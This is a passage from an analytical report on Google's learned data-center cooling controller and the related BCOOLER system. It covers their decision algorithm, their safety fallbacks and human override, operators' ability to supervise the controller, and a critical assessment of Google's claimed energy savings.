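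Fleet-wide efficiency figures don't show how much the learned controller contributed. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025. The average was 1.12 in 2013, so the overhead fell by a quarter in twelve years. Evans and Gao reported a 15 percent cut in overhead at their test site, and the same cut across the whole 2013 fleet would have brought the average to about 1.10. Newer buildings and better equipment could have reduced the overhead as much without a learned controller.

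## How does the autonomous controller choose its settings?

Every five minutes, the autonomous controller decides afresh how the cooling plant should run. Gamble and Gao outline the cycle:

1. The controller, which runs in Google's cloud, takes a snapshot of the plant from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperature that would follow from different combinations of settings.
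3. The controller drops combinations that would break a safety constraint, and those in which it has low confidence.
4. From the rest, it picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use.
5. It sends those settings to the data center, where the local control system checks them against its own limits.
6. If the settings pass, the local control system carries them out.

The 2018 post contains no formulas, so the details of steps 2 to 4 have to come from a related system called BCOOLER. DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane tested this controller in two commercial facilities. Luo and colleagues call its core algorithm "similar" to the one in Google's data centers. They were well placed to compare the two, because first author Jerry Luo is also an inventor on a Google patent application about direct control, *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for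 Industrial Facilities* (Gao, Gamble and colleagues, 2022). Google first filed it in April 2017, a few months before direct control probably began.

Unlike the data center controller, BCOOLER also controlled how many chillers and pumps ran. It had to follow demand that rose and fell with the number of people in the building, while demand in a Google data center is fairly steady. The team added engineering rules to handle both differences. The table shows which details Google has published for its own data centers and which are known only for BCOOLER.

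| Detail | Google's data centers | BCOOLER |
|---|---|---|
| Time between decisions | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Sensor readings | Thousands | 50, chosen from 176 |
| Combinations of settings | "Billions" possible, number scored undisclosed | About 100,000 scored |
| Networks in the ensemble | Undisclosed | 10 |
| How far ahead they predict | Undisclosed | 15 minutes |
| Retraining | Frequency undisclosed | Daily |
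| Weight on uncertainty (α) | Undisclosed | 1 |
| Deliberate exploration | Undisclosed | 5 percent of decisions |

### Listing the options and predicting their effects

BCOOLER had 12 settings to choose at one of its sites, including the water temperature for each of three chillers, the water temperature for the cooling towers and the number of pumps. With only four values for each adjustable temperature, flow and pressure, there were around 10 million combinations.

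Action constraints, which are limits on what the controller may command, reduce the number of combinations of settings it has to consider. A simple one might cap a chiller's setpoint at 42°F (5.6°C). BCOOLER had 59 of them. It built each combination one setting at a time and dropped any combination as soon as a constraint was broken. Most of the values it tried were close to the current ones, with a few further away, so it could make fine adjustments without ruling out a big change. If more than 100,000 combinations were left, it kept a random sample of about 100,000. The whole decision had to take less than a minute, or the sensor readings would be out of date.

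The data center controller must have had the same problem. Gamble and Gao write that it calculates its confidence in each of billions of potential actions. To score a billion combinations in five minutes, every network in the ensemble would have to evaluate more than three million a second. Google has the computers for that, but the controller may equally have scored a sample, as BCOOLER did.

Each of BCOOLER's networks then made 25 predictions for every combination. One was the plant's average power draw over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 were for observation constraints, which are limits on how the plant may respond to a command. For a maximum water temperature, the network predicted the highest reading in that period, because an average could hide a brief violation.

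A controller can always obey an action constraint by never sending a forbidden command. It can only predict whether it will meet an observation constraint, such as a limit on water temperature, because the temperature also depends on the weather, the load and the condition of the equipment. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, find that commands are also straightforward to keep within bounds in electricity grids, and that the main difficulty is keeping the grid itself within bounds.

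The networks learned from records of what the plant did after earlier commands. BCOOLER collected about 10,000 examples a month, roughly one per decision. Google's graph shows a far larger data set, growing from around 12 million examples in September 2017 to more than 80 million in July 2018. At one example every five minutes, that growth would take nearly 800 sites, so Google must have counted examples differently, perhaps by using more frequent readings. Gamble and Gao do not define "example".

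### The two rules

BCOOLER applied two rules to the predictions. In both, "predicted" means the average across the ten networks and "spread" means the standard deviation of their predictions. The first rule keeps an action only if, for every observation constraint,

predicted value + α × spread ≤ limit

For a minimum, such as the lowest permitted water flow, the margin works in the opposite direction. The second rule picks, from the actions that remain, the one with the lowest

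predicted energy + α × spread

The second rule has the same form as the cautious ranking in DeepMind's earlier patent, which Evans and colleagues applied to PUE. The first rule adds a safety margin that the patent lacked, which widens when the networks' predictions of temperature or pressure differ.

Luo and colleagues considered a softer approach, in which breaking a limit would add a penalty to the energy score. They found the penalties very hard to set, because someone would have to decide how many kilowatt-hours to add for half a degree of overheating, and do the same for the other constraints.

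The spread term in the second rule also corrects a bias that comes from searching so many options. Choosing the lowest prediction always favors actions whose power use the model underestimates, and adding the spread penalizes the predictions most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 100,000 actions would all use 400 kilowatts, and that the predictions have independent random errors of about 5 kilowatts. The lowest prediction would be about 378 kilowatts, implying a saving that doesn't exist. The effect is smaller in practice because similar actions get similar predictions, so their errors are not independent.

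In their 2018 post, Gamble and Gao write that the data center controller eliminates actions with low confidence. BCOOLER eliminated an action if its networks disagreed too much about a constraint, but disagreement about energy only worsened the action's score, so it could still be chosen. Gamble and Gao do not specify whether they mean confidence about energy, temperature or both, or how low it has to be.

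### Three candidates and a 45°F limit

Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C) and three candidates satisfy the action constraints. The numbers are invented, and α is 1, as in BCOOLER.

| Candidate | Predicted power and spread | Predicted peak temperature and spread | Temperature + spread | Power + spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 5 kW | 44.0 ± 1.5°F | 45.5°F | 405 kW |
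| B | 410 ± 15 kW | 44.2 ± 0.4°F | 44.6°F | 425 kW |
| C | 415 ± 3 kW | 43.8 ± 0.3°F | 44.1°F | 418 kW |

A has the lowest predicted power, and its predicted temperature is one degree below the limit. But the networks' predictions of that temperature vary so much that the first rule removes A. B has the next lowest predicted power and easily passes the temperature test, but the second rule ranks it below C because its energy estimate is uncertain. The controller therefore picks C, even though it has the highest predicted power of the three.

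The result depends heavily on α. If α were 0.5, A's temperature would come to 44.75°F, so A would pass and then be chosen. Google has not published the value it used in its data centers, so it is impossible to tell how cautious the controller was.

Even an α of 1 leaves a fairly thin margin. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with the spread as its standard deviation, an action at the edge of what the rule allows would break the limit about one time in six. Such actions are probably common, because warmer chilled water saves energy and the second rule pushes the controller toward the limit. The spread also does not capture errors that all ten networks share. Luo and colleagues say that the constraints hold only if the prediction model is correct, and that a small amount of violation was acceptable in their buildings.

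### Choosing an uncertain action on purpose

BCOOLER explored in 5 percent of its decisions, or about 14 a day. It still removed actions that failed the temperature test or other constraints, but it subtracted the spread from the predicted energy instead of adding it. In the example, A is still removed, B scores 395 and C scores 412. B now ranks first because it might use much less energy than the networks predict.

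BCOOLER did not automatically take the favorite when it explored. It drew an action at random, with better scores getting higher probabilities:

probability of an action ∝ exp(−β × (predicted energy − α × spread))

Luo and colleagues set β to 0.01. If the scores are in kilowatts, the controller would have a 54 percent chance of choosing B and a 46 percent chance of choosing C, so exploring would be close to a coin toss. But they do not state the units, and they call β a "temperature", which such formulas usually divide by. If they divided by β instead, the controller would choose B almost every time.

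Trying B wastes little energy. If it really uses 425 kilowatts, ten more than C's prediction, running it for five minutes wastes less than one kilowatt-hour. The next day's networks then have a real result for an action whose energy use was uncertain. If B turns out to use 408 kilowatts and the spread shrinks, the controller will choose it over C in ordinary decisions from then on. The more serious risk is that the temperature predictions are also poor for unfamiliar settings, in which case the first rule would give less protection than it appears to.

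Google has not disclosed whether the data center controller explored, but Evans and colleagues included an exploring mode in their patent, which makes it plausible. However, Gamble and Gao write that uncertainty estimates ensure that the system implements only high-confidence actions. Taken literally, that would rule out choosing a setting because its energy use is uncertain, unless they meant only confidence about safety.

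### Colder water from the towers

One of the strategies that BCOOLER found was to make the cooling towers work harder so that the chillers could work less. The bigger the temperature difference between the building's chilled water and the water from the towers, the more work a chiller needs to move heat from one to the other. The theoretical minimum is

work ÷ heat moved = (T_warm − T_cold) ÷ T_cold

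with temperatures in kelvin. For cold water at 7°C and tower water at 29°C, this gives 22 ÷ 280, or about 7.9 percent of the heat moved. With tower water at 24°C it is 17 ÷ 280, or 6.1 percent, a reduction of nearly a quarter. Real chillers need considerably more than the minimum, but they also benefit from a smaller difference.

Colder tower water requires faster fans, which draw much more power. For example, a plant's chiller might draw 300 kilowatts and its tower fans 40, for a total of 340. Running the fans faster might raise their draw to 60 and lower the chiller's to 270, saving 10 kilowatts. Speeding them up again might raise the fans' draw to 100 but lower the chiller's only to 255, increasing the total to 355. The towers can't cool the water below the wet-bulb temperature, so each further degree takes more fan power than the last.

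The best balance therefore shifts with the humidity, the load and the number of machines running. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, Trane's rules kept the tower setpoint fixed, while BCOOLER varied it and chose colder water on average. Total power was lower at the colder settings. The comparison covers a few moments when the weather, load and equipment in use were similar, so it supports the physical explanation but doesn't measure how much energy this strategy saved.

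Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator, noticed that the 2018 system produced colder water in winter. This may have been the same strategy, or the colder water may have saved energy in a different way. In cold weather the towers can often do all the cooling, and if the chillers were off, colder water could not have reduced their energy use. It could still have saved energy inside the building, where air handlers need less water or less airflow when the water is colder. Fuenffinger's remark doesn't show which of these happened.

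### Is this reinforcement learning?

ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* reported that the 2018 system used reinforcement learning, which it described as learning by trial and error. Gamble and Gao's post doesn't use the term "reinforcement learning", but Luo and colleagues use it for BCOOLER and for the core algorithm that they compare with the data center one.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts BCOOLER but does not count Google's data center cooling without a public primary source. The survey is inconsistent, because its discussion of BCOOLER refers to "earlier reinforcement learning for Google data-center cooling."

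In the 2017 patent application, Gao and colleagues write only that the neural network "may be trained using reinforcement learning," which does not meet the survey's standard. The 2022 paper comes closer. It describes the algorithm's main steps, and most of its authors worked at DeepMind or Google, which built the data center controller. It is reasonable to conclude that the 2018 controller used reinforcement learning as Luo and colleagues use the term, although "similar" could allow for important differences.

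BCOOLER's networks estimated what would happen if the controller took a given action and then continued with its existing policy. The controller picked the action with the best estimate, recorded the result and used it to retrain the networks the next day. Textbooks call this alternation between evaluating and improving a policy "policy iteration", a standard form of reinforcement learning.

Within a single day, however, BCOOLER was hard to distinguish from ordinary prediction followed by a search. It looked only 15 minutes ahead, or three decisions. Switching a chiller on or off committed the plant for two hours, and the team replaced the learned choice with hand-written rules for those decisions. A patent by Evans and colleagues describes an option that looks further ahead, predicting PUE over the next day assuming the system will keep making the best choice every hour. No public source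 shows that Google used it.

"Trial and error" suggests a controller that learns by making mistakes in a working data center, but BCOOLER learned mainly from records and tried uncertain actions only after screening them. Controllers that don't carry this label may also experiment. For example, the model-predictive controller that Lazic and colleagues built also relied on random exploration, within safe limits. For safety, it is more useful to know how often a controller experiments, and within what limits, than which family of methods it belongs to.

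Retraining matters for validation because it changes the networks being tested. BCOOLER's networks changed every day, so a test in June covered different networks from those running in July. Gamble and Gao present improvement with more data as an advantage of the data center controller, which implies that Google retrained it too. They do not explain what checks a new version had to pass before it began controlling the plant. For BCOOLER, Luo and colleagues decided whether to deploy a new model mainly by using a combined score from their engineering checks.

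## What limits, fallbacks and human overrides surrounded the controller?

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms for the autonomous controller, most of which don't depend on what the neural networks have learned. The equipment limits, the old control rules and the operators' override switch change far less often than the networks.

### The eight mechanisms

Two safeguards apply before a command reaches the equipment. The first, uncertainty estimation, discards actions in which the controller has low confidence, to guard against wrong predictions in unfamiliar conditions. The second, two-layer verification, guards against bad commands from any cause, including programming errors. The cloud software checks the chosen action against constraints that the operators defined, and the local control system then checks the instructions against its own constraints.

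The local check adds the most protection if engineers wrote its constraints independently. If they copied the operators' list, they would also have copied any omissions. Gamble and Gao also do not say what happens to an instruction that fails the local check. The local control system could refuse it, trim it to the nearest permitted value or end AI control. In the buildings where BCOOLER ran, the local system could modify an action before passing it to the equipment. The records then have to show the setting the equipment actually used, or the networks will learn from commands that it never carried out.

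The cloud and the plant communicate constantly as a safeguard against a broken link. In systems like this, the remote software usually sends a regular signal, and the local system takes over when the signal stops. Google has not published how long its local system waits before taking over.

Continuous monitoring checks whether the controller is violating a safety constraint. An action that passes every check in advance can still cause a violation, for example if a valve sticks. Monitoring detects the violation only after it has begun, unless the alarm threshold is stricter than the real limit.

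If the controller violates a constraint, automatic failover moves the plant to a "neutral state" without waiting for a person. This matters most at night, when few people are watching. Gamble and Gao do not define the neutral state. It may mean running on the site's ordinary rules or using a set of cautious preset values. Freezing the current settings would be a poor choice, since they may have caused the violation.

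Smooth transfer prevents sudden changes during a failover. If the controller had set the cooling tower water to 60°F (15.6°C) and the rules call for 70°F (21.1°C), an immediate switch could stop several fans at once and increase the load on the chillers. The seventh mechanism is the site's rules and heuristics, a backup that can run the plant whenever AI control ends. The eighth is human override, which is for problems that the automatic checks miss and supersedes the controller's actions.

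### The price of a narrow operating range

Google set a narrow operating range for the controller. This keeps the plant close to conditions engineers already understand, which protects it even when nobody has recognized a fault.

Gamble and Gao don't say how much it reduced the energy savings. The reduction may have been small for settings that can move gradually, because the energy wasted near the best setting usually grows with the square of the distance from it. If moving a water temperature to its best value would save 10 kilowatts, moving it halfway would save about 7.5. More of the savings are lost when they come from switching off a whole machine, because going only halfway may save nothing.

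Tight limits can also waste energy without making the plant safer. Luo and colleagues regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with Trane's conventional rules. Several times, the rules had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. In other cases, the constraints conflicted and left no permitted action. The team worked with Trane to relax or repair these constraints.

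### Why ordinary controls can carry much of the safety case

The design resembles the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, summarizes it as switching between a high-assurance subsystem and a high-performance one. Google did not make this comparison, and Gamble and Gao do not mention Simplex.

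In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with an example in which engineers have two sorting programs, a fast one they can't verify and a slow one they can. The fast program can rearrange the items in the list but can't add, delete or alter them, and a small program checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The list therefore always ends up correctly sorted, whatever faults the fast program has.

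Physical systems are harder because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex instead allows a command if it would keep the system within its stability margin. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has complex flight control software for normal use and a simpler backup that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can handle.

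Engineers can protect the servers without proving that the complex neural networks will keep predicting well. They have to show that the local control system blocks forbidden commands, that the site can leave AI control, and that its simpler rules can then cool it. They can test the blocking by deliberately sending forbidden commands, and the rules had already run the plant before the AI controller was installed. If all of this holds, a bad network wastes electricity but doesn't overheat the servers.

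Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part acts in time, and that it works despite the faults the designers considered. Google's design looks good on corruption, since the networks run in the cloud and the rules run on site. Acting in time is more difficult. A plant can recover only if

current temperature + warming rate × time until the fallback takes effect ≤ limit

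Suppose, in an invented example, that the water is at 18°C and must not exceed 20°C. A fault warms it by 0.3°C a minute, and the fallback rules need ten minutes to start another chiller. The water will reach 21°C, even though every earlier command was within its limits. To prevent this, the controller would have had to keep the water at 17°C or below, or keep more cooling capacity running. Gamble and Gao describe checks on commands and on safety constraints, but they don't say whether any of these checks ensures that the rules could recover from the state a command produces. Google may have built a margin for this into its temperature limits.

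Conventional controls also fail on their own, as the chiller controls did in the Netherlands in July 2026. Falling back to the site's rules can't make the plant safer than it would normally be under those rules.

### Five faults to try against the design

In one of BCOOLER's buildings, a sensor inside a chiller had drifted and read 2°F (1.1°C) higher than the master sensor for the water supply. The limit at the master sensor was 45°F (7.2°C). BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F at the master sensor. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, which it is if the master sensor is correct.

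If the master sensor were instead reading 2°F too low, the same behavior would deliver water at 47°F, and this would pass both layers of verification if they relied on that sensor. Monitoring would detect no violation. The networks' predictions might agree, because all the networks were trained on the same faulty readings. The fallback rules could also be using the wrong temperature. The best protection is an independent measurement, such as the air temperature at the servers, or a routine comparison of sensors that should agree. Google may well do both, but Gamble and Gao mention neither.

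Fixing a sensor can also cause trouble. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor while the controller kept the setpoint at 47°F, the water would actually be at 47°F until the networks adapted. Monitoring should catch this, because the master sensor would show the true temperature.

The managers of BCOOLER's buildings had never before had to express their knowledge as formal constraints. They could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they could not list every unacceptable situation in advance. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some of which could change over time.

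If a limit was never specified, both layers of verification can miss a violation of it, and monitoring cannot detect one. Conventional rules may never have taken the plant near that limit, but a controller that searches for savings is more likely to violate it. Gao told Trellis that the AI had suggested reducing a water flow that conventional logic would increase, and a suggestion like that is safe only if someone has specified the minimum flow. The narrow operating range is the best automatic safeguard against a missing limit. Beyond that, an operator has to notice that something looks wrong.

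A lost cloud link should be the easiest fault to handle, because the local control system and the rules are on site. The main question is how long the local system waits before taking over. If it tolerated three missed updates, the plant would run on old settings for about 15 minutes. That is harmless on a mild night but riskier if a storm has cut the link and is also disturbing the power supply.

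A partial failure is harder to detect because commands may still get through after some sensor readings have stopped arriving. BCOOLER filled short gaps with earlier measurements, and engineers could adjust how far back it looked. If that period is too long, the controller will treat an old temperature as current, and a check that only tests whether the two ends are connected will not detect the problem.

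Cooling demand in Google's data centers is fairly steady, so the neural networks may have been trained on few examples of a sharp rise. If the servers' power draw jumped from 10 to 12 megawatts just after the controller took a reading, almost five minutes would pass before the next one, and choosing new settings could take another minute. In six minutes, the extra 2 megawatts would produce 200 kilowatt-hours of heat, enough to warm 100 cubic meters of water by about 1.7°C if nothing responded.

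The fast local loops should respond within that time by opening valves and speeding up fans. Once the running machines reach full capacity, another has to start. The 2018 controller did not choose how many chillers ran, so the site's own controls or its operators presumably kept that job. This division helps because starting a chiller in an emergency would not depend on the networks' predictions. Uncertainty estimation might also flag the unfamiliar load, but only at the next five-minute decision.

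Engineers write control rules for the conditions those rules normally produce. During a fallback, the learned controller may hand over a plant with warmer water or slower pumps than the rules have ever had to start from. A gradual transfer can make this worse. If a setpoint may move by only 1°F a minute, a 10°F change takes ten minutes, which is a long time when the plant is already too warm. A sensible design would let settings move quickly toward more cooling and slowly toward less, but Google has not published how its transfers work.

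The BCOOLER tests provide some reassurance about routine handovers. Control alternated daily between BCOOLER and the conventional rules, so the plants switched controllers many times. The team excluded the two hours after each switch from its analysis because the previous controller's effects could linger. These switches were scheduled, but a real failover is more likely during a heat wave or after a breakdown.

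No choice of settings, whether made by a learned controller or by fallback rules, can keep a data center cool when too much of its cooling equipment has failed. In July 2022, Google had to shut down a London data center after several redundant cooling systems failed at the same time in extreme heat, and its cloud services were affected for more than 18 hours, according to TechRadar's *Google says it shut down a key data center to save it*. No report connects the failure to a learned controller.

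### Leaving AI control and returning to it

Operators could exit AI control at any time, and the plant would go back to the site's rules, so they did not have to run the pumps and fans by hand. This made the override easier to use, because a worried operator only had to decide that the rules would be safer for now.

It is unclear whether operators could also override a single setting and leave the rest to the controller. If they had to end AI control for the whole plant, an operator who doubted one pump speed might hesitate to intervene. Google has not disclosed whether the engineers who maintained the cloud software could end AI control remotely.

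*Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* reports that managers could watch a display of the controller's confidence in its actions. The display was of limited use because the controller had already discarded low-confidence actions, so the remaining ones would nearly always look good. If the networks shared a mistake, the display would show high confidence in a bad action.

Operators would benefit more from seeing what the site's rules would do at the same moment and what temperatures the controller predicts. They could then see how unusual an action is and check within minutes whether the plant is responding as predicted. BCOOLER's developers regularly compared its actions with what the rules would have done, partly to confirm that the system was working properly.

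Luo and colleagues also published BCOOLER's rules for entering and leaving AI control:

- The conventional rules ran the plant by default. BCOOLER took over only after an operator on Trane's side flipped a switch.
- BCOOLER lost control automatically if it broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if it could not find any permitted action.
- Either the developers or Trane could switch it off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations.
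- After they had switched it off, Trane had to flip the switch by hand before BCOOLER could resume.

The system could therefore leave AI control automatically, but a person had to restore it after a shutdown. If AI control resumed as soon as the temperature recovered, it might soon break the same limit again, and the plant would swing between two controllers. Requiring a person also gives people a chance to find out what went wrong. The team discovered some faulty sensor data only because BCOOLER had lost control.

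Leaving a controller off until a person restores it costs little. If a controller that saves 40 kilowatts drops out at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and nobody restores it until 8 a.m. on Monday, the site loses 54 hours of savings, or 2,160 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few hundred dollars at typical prices. Google has not published its rules for when the controller can resume control in its own data centers.

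### The tornado watch

The only public account of operators questioning the controller is a summary in Structured Cabling News. During a tornado watch at a Midwestern site, operators found the controller's new settings counterintuitive but later agreed that the settings saved energy. The story appeared as an example of the controller's skill, but it also shows how hard the controller was to supervise, since experienced people could not tell at first whether the settings were right. It is unclear from the summary how long they took to decide or whether they considered using the override. If they needed 20 minutes, the controller would have made about four more decisions by then.

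Peter Pellerzi described a similar reaction on Google's podcast. When the software turned down a chiller, Pellerzi's first thought was "what is it doing?" Pellerzi understood the reason only after watching longer. The software was acting on a weather forecast, so current temperatures alone would not have explained the change.

Operators who repeatedly see strange settings turn out well will reasonably become slower to intervene. That habit is nearly always right, but it delays the override when a strange setting is a real mistake. To supervise the controller well, operators need to know what it predicts will happen and how much spare cooling remains. They also need a rule for when to stop investigating and return to the conventional controls. Because switching back has so little downside, the rule can be simple: if nobody can explain an unusual change within a few minutes and the spare cooling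 is shrinking, operators leave AI control first and investigate afterwards.

### Can people supervise a controller that outperforms them?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Companies automate a process because a computer does it better than an operator, and then ask the operator to check the computer. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how a person can tell which ones to accept. Bainbridge concluded that operators can only judge whether the decisions are broadly acceptable, since they can't follow them all in real time. This is true of Google's controller, which has billions of possible actions every five minutes.

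Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators therefore need automatic alarms to detect problems, which supports Google's choice of continuous monitoring and automatic failover. Someone still has to notice when the alarms stop working.

Good automation can also hide a developing fault. If a heat exchanger slowly clogs, the controller compensates by running the fans faster, and temperatures stay normal until the fans reach full speed. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems also monitor the variables they control for unusual movements. BCOOLER's correction for the faulty chiller sensor saved energy, but it similarly made the fault less noticeable. The controller should also have raised an alert so that someone could repair the sensor.

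Operators may switch a controller off needlessly if they distrust or resent it, or leave it on too long if they trust it too much. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Bainbridge connects this with the value people place on their skills.

Surveys suggest that distrust is now the more common attitude in the industry. The Uptime Institute, a data center research and certification body, used to ask operators whether they would trust an adequately trained AI to make operational decisions. The share saying yes fell from 76 percent in 2022 to 58 percent in 2024 (FOSS Force, 2024). The institute has since asked about separate tasks. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 71 percent of operators would trust AI to analyze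 sensor data and alarms, but only 31 percent would let it choose values such as cooling setpoints within predefined ranges, down from 35 percent a year earlier.

Choosing setpoints within fixed ranges is close to what Google's controller has done since about 2017, so the lack of enthusiasm is striking. But the survey did not specify the type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that many answers reflect reports about consumer chatbots. They also blame a lack of public case studies, because the few companies with experience tend not to share their results. Google's operators had used the recommendation system before the controller took over, so their views could differ considerably from the industry's.

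Bainbridge warned that, over the long term, people who only monitor a process lose the ability to run it, and that the first generation of monitors relies on experience their successors will never get. Operators taking over a manually controlled plant might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for its condition, but data center operators may have only a few minutes after a serious cooling failure. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) calls the loss of skill an often-overlooked risk of AI tools in data centers.

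Google's design eases this problem because the conventional rules take over first, and people step in only if the rules don't work well either. But by then the situation is difficult, and the operators may have had little recent practice. Pellerzi said that when something goes wrong, staff open a video call and colleagues from other sites join to help. Google also practices for failures by shutting equipment off on purpose, though Pellerzi did not say that these exercises included the cooling controller.

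Bainbridge's remedies were simulator training and a short period of hands-on control in each shift. A milder version for a cooling plant would be to run it on the conventional rules on scheduled days. Operators would regularly see how the plant behaves under those rules. These days would also test the fallback, because a plant's equipment changes and rules that have not run for a year may no longer suit it. Any problem would be more likely to appear on a scheduled day than in an emergency. If the controller saves 30 percent, running without it one day in 30 would reduce the average saving by about one percentage point.

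## How strong is the evidence for the energy savings?

Google's claims about energy savings rest on two graphs. The 2016 graph covers a single day at one data center, and the 2018 graph covers about ten months at an undisclosed number of sites. Both probably reflect real savings, but the size of those savings is much less certain because Google has not published the measurements behind either graph.

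### One day in 2016

Evans and Gao tested the recommendation system on a live data center and published a graph of PUE over what they called a typical day of testing. PUE drops sharply when the recommendations start, stays low, and jumps back to a higher, more erratic level when they stop. They reported that the system cut cooling energy by 40 percent and PUE overhead by 15 percent. The site also reached its lowest PUE ever.

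Switching a system on and off within a day is a good test of whether it has any effect. The building and the machines stay the same, so a repaired pump or a cooler season can't explain the drop in energy use. Energy use also rose again after the switch-off, which makes a coincidence even less likely.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. Outdoor temperature and server load change over a day, and Evans and Gao report neither. Switching back to normal settings can also exaggerate the difference. If the system had let the water run warmer than usual, the plant would first have to cool it back down, and PUE would be worse for a while than on an ordinary day. Google also chose which day to show, and Evans and Gao do not say how many days they tested, in which season, or how much the savings varied.

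DeepMind described the 40 percent saving in two ways in its announcement. Near the top, it said Google had cut cooling energy "by up to 40 percent", which is a maximum. Below the graph, it said the system could "consistently achieve" 40 percent, which is a typical result. eWeek's *Google Taps AI to Cut Energy Used to Cool Its Data Centers* (2016) combined the two in its claim that the system consistently cut cooling costs by up to 40 percent. The test site may have reliably reached 40 percent while Google expected less elsewhere, but the announcement doesn't confirm this.

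### What 40 percent of cooling means for the whole building

The two percentages together reveal how much of the overhead was cooling:

0.40 × cooling's share of overhead = 0.15

so cooling's share was 0.15 ÷ 0.40, or about 37.5 percent. That seems low for a data center, but Google counts an unusual amount as overhead. According to Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, a page with its PUE figures since 2008, the total includes substations, water treatment, offices and even employee cafeterias and gyms. Google estimates that its PUE would be 1.06 or less without these extras.

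Evans and Gao did not publish the test site's PUE, so the table uses Google's fleet average at the time, 1.12. It sets the computing energy at 100 units.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 100 | 100 |
| Cooling | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Other overhead | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Total | 112 | 110.2 |
| PUE | 1.12 | 1.10 |

The building's total energy use falls by about 1.6 percent. If 40 percent was the maximum cut in cooling energy and the average was 25 percent, total use would fall by 1 percent. A less efficient site would save more. Demis Hassabis spoke of "several percentage points" of power use in a Bloomberg interview carried by Data Center Knowledge. But even a 3 percent saving would require a starting PUE of 1.25, higher than at any campus Google listed that summer.

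Some press coverage reported savings that are impossible at a PUE of 1.12. eWeek reported a 15 percent cut in overall energy use, but overhead is only 10.7 percent of the total at that PUE, so even eliminating all of it would save less than 15 percent. The Bloomberg article reported a 15 percent improvement in PUE itself, which would bring it to 0.95, and PUE can't go below 1.

In *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, Jonathan Koomey, an expert on data center energy use, called machine learning "an important development" but noted that cooling takes only around 10 percent of a data center's energy. At that share, a 40 percent cut in cooling energy would save 4 percent of the total. Google's data centers were already more efficient than that, so they had less to gain. Koomey thought the possibilities in computing itself were ten times bigger.

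Even a 1.6 percent saving across all of Google's electricity use would be worth roughly $2 million to $3 million a year. This estimate uses Bloomberg's figures of 4.4 million megawatt-hours for Google's use in 2014 and $25 to $40 per megawatt-hour for the prices companies typically pay. It fits Joe Kava's 2018 remark that the project could save millions of dollars.

### The 30 percent of 2018

Gamble and Gao measured the autonomous controller's performance in kW/ton and compared it with a historical baseline from before AI control. The improvement grew from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later. Both percentages are reductions from that baseline, so a plant that had needed 0.50 kW/ton would have needed 0.44 at launch and about 0.35 nine months later. VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018) instead described the data center's performance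 as increasing from 12 percent to 30 percent.

Ten months of operation are more informative than one day because they include a winter and part of a summer. But the 2016 test compared results with machine-learning control on and off within hours of each other, whereas the 2018 comparison is between one period and an earlier one. The 2018 savings estimate therefore includes the effects of everything else that changed in between, such as weather, server load, new equipment and maintenance.

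Weather alone can produce differences as large as the 15 percent reduction in overhead that Evans and Gao reported. Google's fleet-wide PUE fell from 1.13 in the third quarter of 2017 to 1.10 in the fourth, so overhead fell by 23 percent between summer and late autumn. Gao found that PUE also falls steeply as server load rises, until load reaches about 70 percent of its maximum. Gao's before-and-after test in 2014 therefore used only periods with similar load and wet-bulb temperature. Gamble and Gao do not mention any such adjustment, so it's unclear whether they made one.

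Each point on the graph covers the twelve months up to that date. This is a sensible way to even out the seasons once a system has run for a full year. In the first year the figure is less reliable, and how much less depends on what Google counted.

If months before the launch counted as zero savings, the plotted savings would climb for a year even if the controller saved a steady 30 percent from its first day. They would pass 12 percent in the fifth month and reach 30 percent in the twelfth. This can't fully explain the reported rise, since Gamble and Gao describe 12 percent as the performance at launch.

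The seasons probably explain some of the rise in savings, but not all of it. If Google counted only months under AI control, the first points on the graph covered very little time and the later ones added a winter, when the controller learned to make colder water and savings may well have been larger. But a purely seasonal effect should have faded once spring and summer entered the average, and the average kept improving until July 2018. If the average started in September or October 2017, it also included no August.

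New sites could also raise the average. If the first site saved 12 percent and a second site of the same size joined with savings of 40 percent, the average would rise to 26 percent without either site improving. Gamble and Gao do not say how many sites the graph covers or when they joined.

### Did more data make the controller better?

The same graph shows the number of training examples rising. This doesn't demonstrate that such systems get better with more data, although Gamble and Gao write that it does. Training examples accumulate every day the plant runs, so their number will rise alongside anything else that grows over the same months.

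The savings could also have grown during that time because engineers loosened constraints that were tighter than necessary, as the BCOOLER team did, or fixed ordinary software faults.

The claim is still plausible, because trying more settings produces better evidence about them. Google could have tested it by training two copies of the same software, one on the first 12 million examples and the other on all 80 million, and alternating between them at the same site. If the second copy saved more energy, the additional data would probably be the reason.

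### Did direct control save less than the recommendations?

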